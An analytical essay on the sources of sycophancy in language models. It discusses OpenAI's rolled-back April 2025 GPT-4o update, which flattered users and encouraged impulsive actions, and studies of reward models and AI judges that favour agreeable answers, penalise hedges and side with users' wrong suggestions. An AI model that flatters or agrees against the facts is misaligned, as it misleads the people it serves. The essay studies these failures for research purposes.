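On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that users' feedback had helped shape. It began removing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had said more simply that it focused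 too much on short-term feedback.

The formula for the optimum shows how a modest new signal can have such an effect. If a starting model flatters in 20% of answers and the main reward signal subtracts 0.15 for flattery, training at β = 0.1 reduces the rate to about 5%. If a second signal then adds 0.20 for flattery, the total becomes +0.05 and the rate rises to about 29%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights, but the example shows how a model can change sharply when two opposing rewards nearly balance.

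Unlike the comparisons in most public datasets, a thumbs rating applies to a single answer in the user's own conversation, usually with nothing to compare it with. A thumbs-up may therefore reflect the user's mood or the topic as much as the phrasing. The user also wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest reward for agreement in that situation. OpenAI did not report how the update would have behaved without the thumbs signal, so it is unknown how much the signal contributed to the problem.

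Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's behavioural evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The company also tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and this persuaded it to go ahead. But the test relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added to training, so it was a poor way to detect that users' approval had become part of the problem.

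## What reward models and AI judges add to the raters' lean

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a habit in the trained model, even when the reward model reproduces that preference exactly. A reward model that misrepresents the raters' preference can make the habit stronger or weaker. To measure such errors, researchers need people and reward models to judge the same pairs of answers, and few studies have done this. For example, Zhou and colleagues' reward model scored plain answers far above hedged ones, but no raters compared those answers.

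Bharadwaj and colleagues made the comparison for five features of style: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They also tested AI judges, which are language models asked to pick the better of two answers.

### The same pairs for people and models

A language model that adds flattery to an answer may also tidy a clumsy sentence or drop a detail. To control for such changes, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to add a feature such as flattery, then rewrite that version to remove it. People and models compared the two rewrites without seeing the original. Any general polish GPT-4o added should appear in both rewrites and cancel out.

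To study sycophancy, the researchers generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" They told GPT-4o to make the answer more agreeable without going over the top, for instance by validating the user's perspective and mirroring their language. This instruction mixes courtesy with agreement. An altered answer might praise the question, agree that much modern art is lazy, or do both. If raters liked the praise and disliked the agreement, the two effects could cancel out.

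Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. They could declare a tie and had to explain their choice in writing, which may have made them more careful than ordinary raters. Crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged four of the features, and the researchers judged vagueness. The models were four public reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and three AI judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

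The study reports two measures for each feature:

skew = share of pairs in which the model favours the altered version

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's

Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features, which is poor given that two parties choosing at random would disagree in 50% of pairs. It varied widely by feature. Reward models picked the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and disagreed with them in 12.6% of pairs. They picked the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They disagreed with the human majority in more than half the pairs for jargon and for vagueness.

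Vagueness here means covering many points superficially. It isn't the same as hedging, because an answer can make broad claims with complete confidence.

### Equal averages on flattery

People chose the more agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often, so on average the models did not add to the raters' preference for it. But their choices differed from the human majority's in 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs.

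A reward model can prefer flattering responses as often as people do and still disagree with them on some or all pairs. Suppose people prefer the flattering response in pairs 1 to 5 out of ten. A reward model that prefers it in the same five pairs always agrees with them, while one that prefers it only in pairs 6 to 10 never does, yet both have a skew of 50%. Training with the second reward model would lead a language model to flatter in the wrong places, but no more often overall.

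But the 40.6% may reflect noise in the votes more than errors in the reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues report how consistent the three raters were, counting a unanimous vote as 100% and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Consistency was 74.1% for sycophancy, about what random votes would produce. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time and average 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes declared a tie. Three different raters could easily have produced the opposite majority on a given pair, so even a perfectly accurate reward model would often have disagreed with the majority. For vagueness, consistency was 85.7%, so noise is a much less likely explanation for the disagreement there.

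Votes this scattered could mean that raters didn't care about the flattery, or that some liked it and others found it annoying, as participants' comments in *HUMT DUMT* suggested. They could also reflect a mild preference for the agreeable version. Only 85 of the 100 sycophancy pairs had a clear winner, and the formula counts a tie as a choice against the altered version. If "about half" refers to all 100 pairs, the agreeable version won around 59% of the 85 with a clear winner.

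Skew and miscalibration also count only wins, so neither measures how large a bonus the reward models gave to flattery.

### What the training data could have taught

Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly each of the five features correlated with a response being chosen. The average correlation was −0.12 for people's choices on the rewritten pairs and +0.36 for the reward model's. Overall, the reward model tended to choose responses with these features, while people were slightly less likely to choose them.

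Jargon shows how the reward models could fit the choices they saw and still learn something false about what people like. The researchers examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, the collection on which all four reward models were trained. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, it was the chosen answer 54.4% of the time. A reward model that fitted these choices exactly would score jargon about 0.18 higher. But on the rewritten pairs, where the content stays roughly the same, people usually rejected jargon. Jargon probably did better in the training data because of what came with it, such as more expert content.

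The same process could produce a bonus for compliments if better answers also happened to be more complimentary. But it doesn't fully explain why the reward models favoured length and vagueness too much, because both features correlated with preference in the training sample about as strongly as they did with people's choices on the rewritten pairs. The excess may come from the underlying language models, or from patterns that the sample was too small to reveal.

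Skywork combines several existing datasets, including HelpSteer2, OffsetBias and WildGuard. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe its chosen answers as human choices but don't give the share that people made. If AI models supplied many of the labels, those labels could make a reward model differ from the crowdworkers even if it matched its training data perfectly.

### Repair by counterexample

To correct the reward models, the researchers took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add that feature to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models a little further on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per feature, with the original chosen answer still marked as preferred.

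Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

The repair didn't help with sycophancy. Miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, although the margin of error includes no change and even a sizeable improvement. The reward models already chose the agreeable version less often than people did, so counterexamples that taught them to reject flattery widened the gap.

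A reward model can evidently lose much of its preference for jargon and vagueness without becoming worse at ranking answers. This is some evidence that the models learned the preference from accidental patterns in the comparisons. But new examples can also override a preference that came from somewhere else, such as the original training on text. A better test would be to remove the suspect patterns from Skywork and retrain the reward models from the start.

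### The hedge penalty in newer reward models

Reward models penalise hedges much more clearly than they reward flattery. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on questions from four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Three models came from the newer Skywork V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and a much older one from OpenAssistant. Each answer was either stated plainly ("The answer is...") or preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

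A reward model should rank an unhedged correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and an unhedged wrong one last, because a wrong answer is better when it expresses doubt. All five reward models instead scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

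Adding a few words of doubt to a right answer was therefore often enough to make it lose to a wrong one. This is a serious fault, but Fein and colleagues had no human raters, so they can't establish that the reward models departed from raters' choices. Raters who don't know the answer might make the same mistake, just as participants in the Marvin game rarely relied on strongly hedged answers.

Fein and colleagues removed much of the penalty with simple arithmetic. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, then computes a score from that list. The researchers averaged the lists separately for hedged and plain answers and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then subtracted each answer's component along that direction before the model computed its score. The penalty shrank in all five models, while average accuracy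 on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

The corrected models still scored the direct wording higher when they had ranked the plain answers correctly, but they now scored the hedged wording higher when they had ranked those answers wrongly. The models apparently contained some information about their own reliability, which their general bias against hedges had masked.

In a related test, the researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to each correct answer and noted which label the reward model scored highest. A good reward model should score high confidence highest mainly on questions it can answer itself. The correlation between the top-scoring label and the model's own correctness was 0.35 at best and almost zero for the OpenAssistant model.

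### Agreeing when the answer is known

The earlier example of how warranted agreement could become a habit assumed that a reward model couldn't distinguish correct users from incorrect ones. Fein and colleagues tested a case where that assumption doesn't hold. They kept only the questions on which a reward model had scored the correct answer highest, then added a suggested answer to the user's message. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the suggestion.

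| Reward model | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork V2 Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |

Every model sided with a mistaken user in roughly a quarter or more of cases on questions it had just answered correctly, so ignorance of the facts can't be the whole reason reward models favour agreement.

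Some of these errors may not come from a preference for agreement, however. The OpenAssistant model picked the right answer every time without a suggestion, but only 60% of the time when the user suggested that answer. The extra text itself seems to have made it less accurate. The Allen Institute model is a better example of sycophancy, because it accepted nearly all the correct suggestions and more than half of the wrong ones.

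Here, subtracting a single direction couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. The reward models seem not to separate agreement from signals of a good answer. This is plausible if, as in the public datasets, users are often right and raters reasonably prefer answers that agree with them. But again, no people judged the same pairs, and a rater who didn't know the answer might have followed the user's suggestion too.

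### Politeness and apologies

There is less evidence on courteous phrases. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained small reward models on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment. They trained 25 times per dataset on different subsets, so each comparison was in the training data for 20 runs and held out of the other five. They then tested which features of the answers made a reward model better or worse at predicting the rater's choice. Automatic classifiers identified the features, which included politeness, apology, disclaimers and validation.

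In PRISM, the reward models predicted raters' choices less accurately when the chosen answer had a more apologetic first sentence than the rejected one. The drop was larger on new comparisons than on ones from training. The models had apparently learned that the more apologetic answer usually loses, applied this to new cases, and had to memorise the exceptions. The pattern was stronger for disclaimers, though only 2% of the pairs had a disclaimer in one answer but not the other. By contrast, the models predicted more accurately when the chosen answer validated the user more than the rejected one did.

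In Community Alignment, the reward models had learned to score polite answers higher, so they were more accurate when the chosen answer was more polite, again mainly on new comparisons. Apologies made almost no difference to their accuracy on new comparisons.

All the effects of politeness were small. On new PRISM comparisons, politeness contributed an average of 0.05 to the predictions, compared with 0.36 for length and complexity and 0.44 for which language model wrote the answers.

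Verhoeven and colleagues interpret such patterns as overgeneralisation, but a reward model that matched the raters' choice rates exactly would show some of them too. If raters reject the apologetic answer in 60% of comparisons, that model gives their choice a probability of 60% in those cases and only 40% in the rest, so it predicts the less common choice badly. To show that a reward model exaggerates the raters' dislike of apologies, the study would need to compare the model's score gap with the raters' choice rate, and it doesn't report that comparison. Its estimates are also associations and could reflect other qualities of apologetic answers, such as refusing the request.

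Even so, a reward model trained on PRISM would probably discourage apologetic openings, so a tuned model's apologies would have to come from somewhere else. Both datasets differ from developers' private ones, and training on harmlessness comparisons like Anthropic's could easily have the opposite effect.

The large effect of authorship suggests that a stock phrase, such as a compliment, could also earn a higher score because it is part of a popular language model's style. PRISM's first-turn answers came from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to recognise the writing of the popular ones and score it higher. Fein and colleagues found a weaker form of this in all five of their reward models, whose scores correlated slightly with how typical a text was of particular language models. Agreement spread in a similar way in Blank and colleagues' experiments, but nobody has tested whether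 openers do.

### AI judges like flattery more than people do

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, reward models chose the more agreeable, flattering version about as often as people, who chose it in about half of pairs. AI judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85%. Rates this far apart mean that the judges and people disagreed on many pairs. If a judge picks the agreeable version in 80 pairs out of 100 and people pick it in 50, they must differ on at least 30.

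The difference matters because many developers now use AI judges instead of paid raters to label comparisons. Suppose a judge labels pairs like these and chooses the flattering answer 80% of the time. A reward model that matched the judge's labels exactly would score flattery 1.39 higher, whereas one that matched an even split among people would give it no bonus. The first model would learn this bonus even if it made no errors, because it was trained on the judge's choices instead of those of the raters it is meant to predict.

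As with reward models, a high rate doesn't mean the judges give flattery much weight. But once a developer trains on their verdicts, the strength of that preference no longer matters.

AI judges differ from people in other ways. GPT-4-Turbo rewarded formal language more than MultiPref's human raters did. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, searched for such differences without choosing the traits in advance. They applied the method of Movva and colleagues, including its control for length, to 27,734 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment. They also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to judge the same pairs.

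The judges and the human raters chose the same answer about 70% of the time. That is close to the 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors, though on different material, so the judges did not clearly disagree with people more than people disagree with each other. But some of the disagreement was systematic. All three judges favoured answers built on concrete structures and measurable processes over ones that embraced flexibility or uncertainty, while people leaned the other way. This suggests that replacing people with AI judges wouldn't make training more favourable to uncertainty. It doesn't show that judges dislike phrases such as "I think", because the trait concerns an answer's outlook as much as its wording.

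The judges also leaned more towards emotion and empathy than people did. Both disfavoured answers that framed a situation in terms of growth and resilience instead of feelings, but the judges did so by at least seven points more. Training models on the judges' verdicts may therefore make their phrasing more sympathetic.

Human raters, GPT-5.1 and Gemini favoured answers that took a personal stance without mentioning the limitations of AI, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 disfavoured them. A developer who relied on Claude's verdicts could therefore end up rewarding boilerplate disclaimers that human raters would discourage.

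These traits explain only part of the judges' behaviour. Predictions based on them were somewhat more accurate than chance, but much less accurate than those of a neural network with full access to the prompts and answers. Language models wrote and checked the trait descriptions, so labels such as "embracing uncertainty" are approximate.

AI judges can agree with people far less often in other settings. On advice questions from two Reddit forums, one legal and one academic, GPT-5.1 picked the answer with more upvotes only about 30% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On the academic forum, readers tended to upvote short, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 favoured long, formal ones.

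### When the rubric asks for agreement

Developers often give an AI judge a rubric, a written list of what to reward. The rubrics in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' training experiment help explain why emphasising values such as supportiveness led to more inappropriate agreement.

The researchers had another language model, Claude Opus, write the rubrics. They asked it for criteria that would capture each value and didn't mention sycophancy. Its rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views" and marked down those that "challenge the user's position". Its rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A developer who asked only for a supportive model could therefore have trained a sycophantic one without noticing.

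After 1,000 training steps, models whose rubric emphasised a value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of test answers, compared with 36.93% for models whose rubric suppressed it. Emphasis produced the higher rate for all 20 values, by 2.95 percentage points overall and by as much as 5.98 points for supportiveness. The rate under a neutral rubric was 37.89%, so emphasising a value raised it by only about two points.

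That is a modest effect, given that the researchers had searched a list of 3,602 values for ones likely to encourage sycophancy. The experiment shows that a rubric can create a lean towards agreement, but it is weak evidence of how often real rubrics do.

The training method may have amplified small differences in grades. For each prompt, the model wrote several answers, and the program subtracted the group's average from each grade and divided the result by the spread of the group's grades. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the spread is small, so even a slight bonus for agreement becomes a strong signal. The gap between the paired rubrics was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500. It was still widening when training stopped and might have kept growing in a longer run.
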